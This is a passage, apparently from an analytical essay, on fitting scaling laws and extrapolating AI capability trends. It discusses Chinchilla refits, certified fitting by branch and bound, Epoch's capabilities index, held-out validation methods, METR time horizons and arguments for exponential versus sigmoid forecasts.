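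Some of that spread comes from poor optimization. The routine's fitting losses were between 2% and 180% above the true minimum, and more starting points did not always help. On the Llama 3 ladder, a grid of 32 starting points did better than one of 3,125. A fit 180% above the minimum has nearly three times the lowest possible loss, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance with 81 or more runs. The corresponding range therefore includes curves that the data could rule out, and a better optimizer would narrow it.

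The range of 14 to 146 is best read as how far a forecast could move if a developer accepted any fit at least as good as the routine's own. It is weaker evidence of how much uncertainty the data leave. Mlodozeniec and Frei found the extremes by local search, which can miss more extreme fits, so the true ranges for the same cut-off are at least as wide. The synthetic case has neither problem, but they built it to be ambiguous.

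### Checking every possible fit

To separate poor optimization from real ambiguity, an analyst needs to know the lowest fitting loss any setting could reach. Mlodozeniec and Frei find it with branch and bound, which rules out whole regions of settings at a time.

They start by rewriting the formula. Raising the coefficient A raises a prediction, while raising the exponent usually lowers it, so the effect of changing both is hard to bound. With one input, the new version is

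L = E + C r^s

where s is the natural logarithm of x divided by the smallest x in the ladder, C is the loss above the floor at that smallest run, and r equals e^(−a). A larger E, C or r always raises the prediction at every run in the ladder. The two versions describe exactly the same curves.

A box of settings is a range for each constant. The lowest values of all the constants together give the lowest prediction in the box, and the highest values give the highest. Suppose the ladder in the earlier example has a loss of 2.80 at x = 100, and a box has E from 2.5 to 3.0, C from 1.5 to 2.0 and r from 0.80 to 0.85. The lowest prediction in the box at x = 100 is 3.04, so every setting in it overshoots that loss by at least 8%.

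For each run, every setting in the box gives an error at least as large as the distance from the observed loss to the box's range of predictions. Applying the Huber loss to these distances and summing gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box. If a fit already found has a lower loss than that bound, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in half along its widest side and tests both halves. The lowest bound among the remaining boxes limits how much better an undiscovered fit could be. The search stops once the loss of the best fit found is within a chosen tolerance of that lowest bound.

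A variant of the search computes a prediction envelope. It goes through the boxes in order of the highest loss they could predict at the target scale, starting with the highest, and discards those in which every setting fits too badly. When it reaches a box in which every setting fits well enough, it takes the highest prediction in that box as the top of the envelope. A mirror-image search finds the bottom. Mlodozeniec and Frei prove that no fit within the tolerance can predict a value outside the computed envelope, and that the computed envelope is no wider than the exact envelope for a slightly looser tolerance.

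The guarantee covers only settings inside the starting ranges, and it treats each measured loss as exact. Each loss comes from a single training run, and another random seed would have given a slightly different value and perhaps a different envelope. Mlodozeniec and Frei leave this uncertainty to later work.

Computing time is the other limit. For the three-constant formula, each end of the envelope took less than a minute to compute. In the worst case, halving the tolerance multiplies the work by eight with three constants and by 32 with five. Certifying the best fit for the five-constant law was still feasible, and the gaps of 2% to 180% were measured that way. Certifying its envelopes at tight tolerances would have taken more computing than was available, so the ranges on the four published ladders are uncertified.

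### Disagreements that came from the data or the fitting

Researchers argued for years over scaling laws that led to different recommendations before anyone worked out which laws fit the data almost equally well. Much of that disagreement turned out to have causes other than similar fit.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used a different formula. In the same notation, with a and b as coefficients and c and d as exponents, it is

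L = (a/N^(c/d) + b/D)^d

This formula has no floor, and its outer exponent makes the benefit of more data depend on the size of the language model. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that training data should grow more slowly than the number of parameters, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at about the same rate, which meant using much more data.

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, describes a 2024 investigation of the discrepancy by Porian and colleagues. They traced most of it to how the learning rate (the size of each training step) rose and fell, which parameters the researchers counted, and other training settings, rather than to the choice of formula. By changing these they could reproduce either result, though they had only 16 training runs to fit. The two conflicting studies had fitted different data, so this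 was never a case of two models fitting the same data equally well.

Formulas can fit the same data almost equally well and still extrapolate differently. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) combines Hoffmann's separate exponents with Kaplan's coupling in one formula. On one large set of runs, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss and the combined formula 99.8%. The combined formula's advantage in extrapolation depended on the direction. The Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large when extrapolating to larger language models (1.48 against 0.47) and about twice as large when extrapolating to more data. On the most distant runs, the errors were 2.46 and 2.32, a difference within their uncertainty.

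Hoffmann's own fit had a simpler fault. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to data rebuilt from a published scatter plot, with each run's loss read from the colour of its dot to within about 0.01. This recovered 240 usable runs out of more than 400. The refit had a higher loss floor and a larger data exponent than Hoffmann's.

| | Hoffmann's fit | Besiroglu's refit |
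|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Data coefficient B | 411 | 2,085 |
| Data exponent β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| E + B/D^β at 10 billion tokens | 2.275 | 2.276 |
| E + B/D^β at 500 billion tokens | 1.884 | 1.927 |
| E + B/D^β at 10 trillion tokens | 1.775 | 1.854 |

The data coefficient differs fivefold, yet at 10 billion tokens the floor and data term add up to almost exactly the same loss. The fits differ by about 2% at 500 billion tokens, the most that Hoffmann's team used, and by 4% at 10 trillion. The floor and exponent trade off as they did in the one-input example. However, the fits were not statistically tied, because Besiroglu and colleagues found that the refit made the observed losses so much more probable that chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

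Hoffmann's team had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. Averaging makes each change in the loss smaller, so the optimizer stopped too early. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains an implausibly narrow confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent for how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval so narrow would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own interval was roughly 50 times wider.

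The paper also introduced an error by rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Few readers could have caught such mistakes from published papers. Of the 51 papers Li and colleagues surveyed, 23 did not describe the method for optimizing the fit, and only 19 came with analysis code.

A second fitting method from Hoffmann's paper is also biased. It fixes a compute budget, trains language models of several sizes within that budget, and fits a parabola to loss against the logarithm of size. The parabola's minimum estimates the best size. The developer repeats this for several budgets and draws a line through the minima. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the method gives wrong estimates even on noise-free data generated from the Chinchilla formula. The true curve is steeper on one side of its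 minimum than on the other, so the fitted parabola's minimum is in the wrong place. With sizes spread widely around the optimum, the extrapolated number of tokens was 5% too low. When one exponent was three times the other, it was 23% too low.

Czech and colleagues found that, on data from Meta's Llama 3 ladder, the parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the whole formula. They estimated that this error would waste 6.5% of the compute budget for the largest Llama 3 model, or about $1.4 million. The waste is much smaller than the 60% error because loss changes slowly near the best model size. When Czech and colleagues removed budgets where the runs fell to one side of the minimum or the parabola was nearly flat, the two methods agreed closely, so the design of the ladder had caused most of the difference.

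Czech and colleagues also offer a better way to fit the whole formula. In one simulation, the total error was hundreds of billions of times more sensitive to some combinations of the constants than to others, and changing A or B hardly affected it. But for any fixed α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares gives their best values exactly. The optimizer then searches over only the two exponents, and the ratio of greatest to least sensitivity falls to about 11.

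This makes the best fit easier to find but does not show how many other settings fit nearly as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei add that the shortcut does not work with the usual Huber loss on logarithms, which in their experience gives better extrapolations.

### Conclusions that hold across the fits

Some of the advice from scaling laws still holds when the inputs change. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differ from those the standard formula gives for the listed architectures, by 7% on average and by up to 15%. Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the scaling law with the reported counts, the standard ones and a third version that nearly matched the reported ones. All three gave about 20 tokens per parameter.

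The algebra suggests why the ratio is sturdier than a forecast of loss. Training compute is about 6ND, so for a fixed budget a larger language model means proportionally less data. The loss is lowest where a small shift in either direction gains nothing, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The Chinchilla scaling law models loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. At a fixed compute budget, loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. This condition omits the floor E, the constant that trades off most freely against the exponents. At Chinchilla's actual size, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, Besiroglu's refit nearly satisfies the condition, with both sides about 0.028. In Hoffmann's fit the sides are 0.029 and 0.041, so the best ratio under that fit has more data, about 70 tokens per parameter. Training models of different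 sizes on the same compute budget can also measure the best ratio directly, because the runs fall on both sides of the minimum, whereas no run reaches the floor.

Even so, the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters is less certain at larger scales. Besiroglu and colleagues found their refit consistent with ratios from 4 to 40 at 10^26 FLOP, so the best language model trained with that much compute could have anywhere from 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

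Schaeffer and colleagues also found an error in counting parameters that does change the fit. They added or subtracted the same number of parameters for every model, as a researcher might by including or leaving out the table that converts tokens into numbers. The largest change was about 40 million parameters, nearly the size of the smallest model. Across that range, the fitted exponent α rose from 0.20 to 0.48 and the floor from 1.57 to 1.90, and the best ratio was no longer constant as compute grew. Multiplying every count by the same factor shifted the ratio but left the exponent and floor almost unchanged. They still conclude that developers can rely on Chinchilla's advice, which is reasonable for the ratio within the range of the ladder.

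Forecasts of loss far beyond the ladder can also succeed. In 2026 Held and the Marin community, an open project that trains language models, published a scaling law fitted to small runs and a forecast for a much larger one. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the public description of one model in the Delphi suite, the team registered the forecast in advance. That run used 10^23 FLOP, about 300 times the compute of the largest runs in the fit, and its final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. For the first curve in the one-input example, a 0.2% error in loss at x = 30,000 corresponds to an error of only about 9% in compute.

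The same 81 small runs are one of Mlodozeniec and Frei's four ladders, so predictions from fits at least as good as the standard routine's differed by a factor of 14 or more when extrapolated almost as far. Marin's successful forecast is compatible with that spread, because one curve in a wide set can be right. Marin could not have picked its curve after seeing the result, so the forecast is better evidence than a good fit to past runs. But it is a single success, and a team whose forecast missed might be less likely to publicize it.

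Marin's training method may have helped. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a recipe that sets the model size, data and learning rate from the compute budget, and lowers the learning rate by a fixed rule as training gets longer. Porian's team found that such settings can change a scaling law, and if they are badly chosen at some scales, the runs no longer lie on one smooth curve. If a developer changes the recipe for the large run, that run may fall off the curve, however well the formula fitted the smaller runs.

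Marin also forecasts benchmark scores. Below about 10^21 FLOP, its AI models score close to chance, even while the probability they assign to correct answers improves smoothly. The team therefore fits the scaling law to measures based on those probabilities, then converts the result into a benchmark score using a sigmoid fitted to other developers' AI models. Either step can introduce errors into the score forecast, even when the loss forecast is accurate.

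## Choosing the curve that best predicts held-out results

Marin tested its scaling law by publishing a forecast, training the large language model and comparing the result with the forecast. Few analysts can do that when choosing a curve, because the data that would distinguish the candidate curves do not exist yet. With held-out prediction, they can imitate that test by hiding some of the data they already have, fitting each curve to the rest and comparing its predictions with the hidden data. On this view, analysts should extrapolate the curve with the smallest error on the hidden data.

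### The case for letting prediction decide

Testing curves on held-out results measures how well they predict, which is what a forecaster needs. Two analysts who disagree about what drives AI progress can run the same code on the same data and get the same score, and a reader who trusts neither can run it again. The curve an analyst hoped for can also score worse than the others.

Held-out prediction guards against overfitting, which is fitting a curve to random errors in the data as well as to the trend. Suppose the trend in a score is a steady rise of 10 points a year. Noise adds one point to the measurements in years one, three and five, and subtracts one point in years two and four. A straight line fitted to these five measurements misses the trend's value in year six by 0.2 points. A fourth-degree polynomial, which has five parameters, passes through all five measurements but misses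 year six by 31 points. A held-out measurement from year six would therefore rule out the polynomial, even though it fits the first five years better.

### Penalties for extra parameters

Information criteria approximate such a test without hiding any data. They start from the likelihood L, the probability that a model gives to the observed data at its best parameter values, and add a penalty for the number of parameters, k. With n data points, the two most common are

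AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Lower values are better for both the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). AIC estimates how much information a model loses about the process that produced the data, relative to other models, and so how well it would predict new data from that process. BIC is based on a large-sample approximation of the probability of the data under a model, averaged over its parameter values and weighted by their prior. The difference between two models' BICs therefore measures how strongly the data favour one over the other, but the favoured model does not always predict better.

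With 15 data points, about as many as analysts have for AI trends, each extra parameter raises the BIC penalty by ln 15, or 2.71. Because BIC subtracts twice the log-likelihood from the penalty, the parameter improves the BIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1.35. For AIC the threshold is 1, whatever the number of points. With 15 points and normally distributed errors, the parameter must cut the sum of squared errors by more than 16.5% to improve the BIC and by more than 12.5% to improve the AIC.

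Neither the BIC threshold nor the AIC threshold is high. If the true trend is a straight line and an analyst adds a squared term, noise alone will make the curve pass the BIC threshold in about 15% of data sets of this size and the AIC threshold in about 21%. An analyst who tries several kinds of bend is more likely to mistake noise for a real one.

### A bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes an index that gives a good example of both criteria at work. Most benchmarks last only months or a few years before the best AI models reach the top, so no single benchmark covers a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many of them into one scale with the formula

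score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. As with METR's horizons, the fit does not use release dates.

The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its scale has no natural units, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The index now covers 264 AI models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch refits everything together, so old values can move a little when new scores arrive. One number per AI model is a simplification. For example, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models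 did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

Ho and colleagues drew a straight line through the frontier AI models, those that set a new record when they came out. Extending the line to October 2028 gave a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called the forecast naive, and the interval assumes that the trend stays straight.

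A later Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, compared one line with two lines joined at a break, using 17 frontier points from December 2021 to December 2025.

| Trend | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two joined lines | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Both criteria favour two lines over one. The best-fitting break is in April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The table implies that the break raised the log-likelihood by about 4.6, more than the 2.8 that BIC requires for two extra parameters with 17 data points.

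That margin depends on how the analyst counts the break date. In the table, it counts as one parameter, like a slope, but Epoch found it by trying 5,000 candidate dates and keeping the best. That search has far more ways to fit noise than an ordinary parameter does. If the date counted as a little more than two parameters, the two-line model would lose its advantage on BIC.

Epoch also resampled the 17 points 2,000 times. The two lines had the better AIC in 90% of the resampled data sets and the better BIC in about 80%. These rates probably overstate the evidence for a break, because a resampled set repeats some points and drops others, and a flexible curve can fit fewer distinct points more easily. The 90% interval for the break date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. It ends just before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long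 chain of steps before answering. If reasoning models caused a sudden jump, the estimated break would likely come too early, because lines that have to meet cannot jump and must bend beforehand to reach the higher level in time.

Epoch left a comparison with smoothly accelerating curves for later. An information criterion can only rank the models that an analyst gives it.

### Leaving out one point at a time

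Analysts can test prediction more directly by leaving out each data point in turn, fitting the model to the others, and recording the probability it gave to the missing point. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, define the leave-one-out score as

Σ ln p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

where yᵢ is the point left out and y₋ᵢ is all the rest. A higher score is better. The sum estimates how well the model would predict a fresh data set of the same size from the same process. The logarithm makes a confident miss very costly, so a model has to get its uncertainty right as well as its central forecast. Under some conditions, information criteria give the same answer as this score when there are enough data, as *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) explains.

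To see whether the difference between two models exceeds the noise, the analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's at each held-out point. The standard error of the summed differences is their standard deviation multiplied by √n, where n is the number of points. Suppose one curve beats another by a total of 2.0 over 15 points, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error is 0.6 × √15, or about 2.3. The lead is smaller than its standard error, so a few different points could have reversed it.

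Comparing the difference in two models' held-out scores with its standard error is too lenient a check for AI trends. In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) simulated thousands of data sets from known processes. The standard error was often too small when the models made similar predictions, when the data contained outliers that neither model allowed for, or when there were fewer than about 100 observations. Trend curves fitted to 15 frontier AI models usually meet the first and last conditions. More data may not fix the problem when two curves are nearly identical.

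Sivula and colleagues note that if two models make similar predictions, an analyst loses little by picking the wrong one. This holds when new data resemble the existing data, but not for extrapolation.

A large dataset can also provide only a few useful tests. To check how well Moss's four curves predict a new AI model's results, an analyst would have to leave out all of one AI model's results at a time, which would give a couple of dozen tests instead of thousands. Sivula and colleagues expect the number of these left-out groups to determine how noisy the comparison is.

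### Leaving out the future

Leave-one-out scores have a more basic weakness for forecasting, which is that they mostly test interpolation. If the hidden point is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, the fit still includes AI models released before and after it. Any smooth curve that passes close to those neighbours will also pass close to the hidden point.

Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, point out that this makes the score too optimistic, because information from the future helps to predict the past. Their remedy is to hide everything after a given date. The analyst picks a minimum number of observations, L, fits the model to the first L, and scores its prediction of the next M observations. Then the analyst adds one more observation to the fit and repeats until the data run out. With N observations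 in all, the leave-future-out score is

Σ ln p(yᵢ₊₁, …, yᵢ₊M | y₁, …, yᵢ), summed from i = L to i = N − M

Leave-future-out cross-validation estimates how well a model predicts M steps ahead from past data alone. Refitting a Bayesian model at every step can take a long time, so Bürkner and colleagues reweight the last fit to allow for new observations, and refit only when a diagnostic shows that the weights have become too unstable to trust.

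Their simulated series had 200 observations, with a minimum of 25 for the first fit, which gives 172 tests when forecasting four steps ahead. The method tests the right thing, but AI trends offer very few tests. A series of 15 AI models with a minimum of five gives only seven, and these overlap because most of the hidden points in one test are also hidden in the next.

Expanding-window validation uses the same procedure with a simpler score. The analyst records the gap between the forecast and the later measurements, usually as a root mean square error, and ignores the probabilities. This score estimates the typical error at a chosen forecasting distance over the period the data cover.

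### Epoch's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) applied expanding windows to AI progress on a larger scale. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which AI models write machine-learning code. Epoch built the last two with item response models like Moss's, adjusting WeirdML for questions that can be guessed or that have a ceiling below 100%.

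It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the measure, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are parameters.

| Curve | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | constant rate |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and other models | can jump and change slope |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or two with a break, chosen by BIC | can change slope once |
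| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | speeds up slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | speeds up steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | speeds up |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | speeds up by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

METR's measure is the logarithm of the time horizon, so the global linear curve represents exponential growth in the horizon, and the exponential curve represents growth as an exponential of an exponential.

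Epoch then prepared each data set in four ways. One kept only the AI models that set a record on release. Another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, one by holding the best score flat until a new model beat it, the other by drawing a straight line between one record and the next. The straight line keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

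Each window started with at least four or five points for every curve, which meant January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch fitted the curves to the window, measured their errors on later data, added an observation and repeated the process. It calculated errors for the next point and for all points within three, six, nine and 12 months, having chosen six months in advance as the main test. For the two data sets made of releases, it averaged the errors both by release and by day, so that months with many releases would not count for more.

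Epoch's set of best-performing fits could include more than the curve with the lowest average error. Epoch dropped one observation at a time (or, for daily data, one block of 10%), compared the errors again, and added any curve that beat the overall best in at least 5% of these trials. With fewer than 20 observations, one deletion is more than 5% of the trials, so a single influential AI model can bring a curve into the set. The rule is generous, and Epoch describes it as approximate, not as a formal test. The result is a Rashomon set defined by stability instead of a fixed tolerance ε.

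The reasoning split best predicted held-out results on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their trend was two to three times as steep as that of other AI models. But several other accelerating curves also performed well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate. In a later fit to the ECI, it estimated that the frontier had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with six for non-reasoning models, but that estimate assumes reasoning models follow a separate trend.

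The single straight line predicted best on WeirdML. Epoch suggested that the test suits reasoning models less because it allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. Epoch also noted that WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real break.

### How much the result can bear

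The study gives good evidence that a single straight line from 2023 describes three of the four measures poorly. Four ways of preparing the data led to the same broad conclusion, and the comparison could have favored the line, as it did on WeirdML.

The agreement among the three measures is weaker evidence than it appears. The ECI includes MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, three of the benchmarks from which Epoch built the mathematics index. It also tracks METR's horizons closely, and Ho and colleagues found that it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The three results therefore share much of their evidence. They also share the effect of a speed-up around the end of 2024, when AI models began improving faster than before, which affected the predictions of every curve fitted to earlier data. Because the windows overlap, the same months count many times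 in the average error. A ranking built this way mainly shows which curves predicted well through one speed-up, and gives little indication of how well they would predict through the next change.

Hindsight favors the winning curve in particular. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, three months after the earliest ECI window ended and eight months after the earliest window for METR's horizons. A forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to and little reason to consider one. Epoch included the split in 2026 because the speed-up had already happened. Testing on held-out data cannot remove this advantage, because the analyst had already seen that data when choosing the curves.

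Epoch restricted all its smooth curves to constant or accelerating growth and did not include a sigmoid, so only the two curves made of separate lines could show growth slowing. These choices suit the question of whether progress had sped up, but they mean the best-performing fits cannot serve as a full range of forecasts.

A similar limit applies to tests of how quickly analysts could detect a future speed-up. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months, but they simulated a sudden change at one date and searched for that kind of change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's summary of the work for general readers, says that real accelerations might be more continuous, which would require other methods.

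The most serious difficulty is that forecasts reach much further ahead than the held-out results. If one curve has ECI rising by a constant 14 points a year, and another starts at the same level and rate but its yearly rate steadily increases by two points each year, the second is ahead by t² points after t years. After six months its lead is a quarter of a point, while the interval around Gemini 3 Pro's score alone is about seven points wide. After five years its lead is 25 points, which is a 32-fold difference in time horizon if five points still equal one doubling.

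Past data help a little, because the bend would have built up over the years already measured. But over a four-year record, the faster curve differs by at most four points from a straight line joining its ends, which is within the noise on a single score. Nobody can test a five-year forecast directly, because that takes five years of held-out data plus a few years to fit, and Epoch's record of the ECI frontier goes back only to December 2021.

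Defenders of held-out prediction can answer part of this criticism. Epoch chose the six-month test before comparing the curves, so it could not pick a forecast length that favoured one of them. It also checked its results across data sets, error measures and deletions, which left less room to favour a curve in other ways. Analysts can design the hidden set to match the question, as METR does by leaving out whole families of tasks and as leave-future-out scores do by hiding later results. Analysts who rely on simplicity or on a causal story also choose their curves after seeing the data, usually without any check that could prove them wrong.

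Pre-set rules stop an analyst from adjusting the test until the preferred curve wins, but they don't show that accuracy at six months carries over to five years, and they can't add a curve that nobody thought of. For a forecast a few months ahead, the curve that predicts best in an expanding-window test is a sensible choice, and the other curves in the best-performing set will usually give nearly the same answer. For 2030, those same curves give very different answers, and the test has no data to rank them that far ahead.

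## Keeping the simplest trend until the data rule it out

Held-out tests leave several plausible curves for any forecast more than a few months ahead, so an analyst who wants a single forecast for 2030 needs another reason to choose one. Many forecasters extrapolate the simplest trend that fits the data adequately, which for time horizons is the exponential, and give it up only when new data clearly depart from it. On this view, anyone who predicts a bend has to give evidence for the bend and for its date.

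### Why fewer parameters can improve a forecast

It is not obvious why a simpler curve should predict better, unless nature is simple. Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, recalls that philosophers used to treat simplicity as an obscure idea that took great insight to apply. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober changed that in 1994 with an argument for simplicity that does not assume a simple world.

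Forster and Sober compared families of curves. The family of parabolas contains every straight line, so the best parabola always fits past data at least as well as the best line. But part of that better fit is overfitting. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike had shown that a family's best log-likelihood overstates how well it will predict new data, on average by about one unit per adjustable parameter. The AIC subtracts this excess. From this, they concluded that simplicity, counted in adjustable parameters, matters because it helps analysts estimate predictive accuracy.

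Suppose an analyst has 15 evenly spaced scores, each with an independent error of about one point, and wants to forecast half as far ahead as the record is long. If the true trend is straight, the forecast has a standard error of 0.9 points from a fitted line and 2.9 points from a fitted parabola. If the true trend curves, the line's forecast has an additional error because it leaves out the curve. The line and the parabola forecast equally well on average when the size of the true coefficient on the squared term equals the standard error of its estimate. When the coefficient is smaller, the line forecasts better on average, at any distance ahead.

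This is a good argument for ignoring a slight bend in a short, noisy series, but it depends on the true trend being a line or a parabola throughout. If the trend starts to bend after the last measurement, the data won't show the bend, and counting parameters cannot reveal it.

### METR's case for the exponential

In an appendix to METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic fits to the horizons of AI models released since 2019. The exponential explained at least 96% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.96), while the other two fitted poorly. Because Kwa and colleagues had only 12 frontier AI models and the two-parameter exponential already fitted so well, they thought curves with more parameters would probably overfit.

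They considered a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon itself grows exponentially:

log h = a + b e^(c(t + d))

With a small c, this curve is almost a plain exponential over the measured dates, so it can always fit about as well as one. Changing d has exactly the same effect as rescaling b, so the four constants amount to only three free parameters. Kwa and colleagues also considered a logistic curve, but wrote that without any sign of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

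They had some evidence for the exponential besides its fit to the data. Their early work covered nine AI models from 2023 and 2024, and the trend was unstable, with a doubling time of about three months when they used only the 2024 models. So they wrote 66 very short tasks, which let them measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time over the whole period was 207 days, against 172 days for the 2023–2025 data without the short tasks, a difference within the margin of error. This was a real test, since the older models could have fallen far from the line, but a loose one, since two trends with those doubling times diverge by a factor of 2.7 over four years.

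### How long a sigmoid looks exponential

A logistic curve describes growth that slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling it has used up. If L is its value, K the ceiling and k the initial growth rate, then

growth rate of L = k (1 − L/K)

When L is tiny compared with K, the bracket is almost 1 and the growth is almost exactly exponential. Let E be the exponential that the logistic follows at the start. Solving the equation gives the formula used earlier, L = E/(1 + E/K), so the logistic falls short of the exponential by the fraction

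(E − L)/E = L/K

The shortfall equals the share of the ceiling already reached. The table shows both curves for a ceiling of 1,000 hours, starting from a logistic horizon of 12 hours, which is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 after METR corrected its fitting error in March 2026. The starting rate matches METR's recent doubling time of 131 days.

| Months later | Exponential | Logistic | Shortfall | Logistic's doubling time at that point |
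|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.1 hours | 12 hours | 1.2% | 133 days |
| 14 | 111 hours | 100 hours | 10% | 146 days |
| 17 | 190 hours | 160 hours | 16% | 156 days |
| 27 | 1,000 hours | 500 hours | 50% | 262 days |

METR's confidence intervals often reach a factor of two in each direction, so a 1.2% gap between the exponential and the logistic is far too small to detect. About 6.4 doublings later, the exponential is at 1,000 hours and the logistic is at 500. The doubling time might show the slowdown earlier, because METR can estimate it more precisely than any single horizon, but in 2025 its interval was still about 19% either way. This logistic's doubling time does not lengthen by 19% until the horizon reaches 160 hours, ten times the 16 hours above which METR calls its measurements unreliable.

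Other sigmoids can show even less early sign of a ceiling than the logistic curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) replaces the bracket 1 − L/K with a general damping term, which can be any function that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In one example, the term stays at exactly 1 until the curve reaches half its ceiling. Below that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even unlimited noiseless data could not separate them. An analyst who assumes a logistic curve can still calculate a ceiling from early data, but Sandberg and colleagues call the resulting precision "spurious certainty" because it comes from the assumed shape.

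They also simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the growing case count. Until the epidemic passed its true inflection point, the fitted one stayed close to the date of the forecast. Published forecasts have failed in a similar way. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others later kept forecasting an imminent peak while production rose. A study published in July 2020 estimated that there would eventually be 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

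These cases show that early sigmoid fits put the bend in the wrong place, but they are not evidence that a bend is far off. Hubbert correctly assumed that oil is finite, but he got the date of the peak wrong.

### The Lindy argument

Scott Alexander defends the default in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what produces it. For people who do not, he recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will probably continue for about as long as it already has.

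The law follows from one assumption, that the observer has arrived at a random moment in the trend's life. Suppose the trend will last T years in all and is now a years old. Its age is then equally likely to be any fraction of T. It will last at least another t years if a/T is no larger than a/(a + t), and the probability of that is

a / (a + t)

Alexander dates the present era of AI scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it lasts another two years is 7/9, or 78%. It has an even chance of lasting another seven, so seven years is the median. Alexander calls this the average, but the average under this formula is infinite.

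The same formula gives much weaker support to long forecasts. Moss's linear curve, which represents exponential growth in the horizon, reaches 125 years in July 2032, a little over six years after Alexander's post. The formula gives a seven-year-old trend a 53% chance of lasting that long. So an analyst who accepts the Lindy argument has good reason to extrapolate the exponential to 2028, but only slightly better than even odds that it will hold until 2032.

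The answer also depends on the date from which the trend's age is counted. Alexander writes that this should be the last change in the trend's shape. The best-fitting break in Epoch AI's capabilities index came in April 2024, two years before the post, and a two-year-old trend has about a 50% chance of ending within two more years. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (November 2026) covers a METR study which found that Anthropic's benchmark results had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Counted from October 2025, the trend had a 77% chance in May 2026 of ending within two years. The formula doesn't determine which of these changes counts. A trend can also end by speeding up, so Lindy's law gives no reason to prefer the exponential to a superexponential curve.

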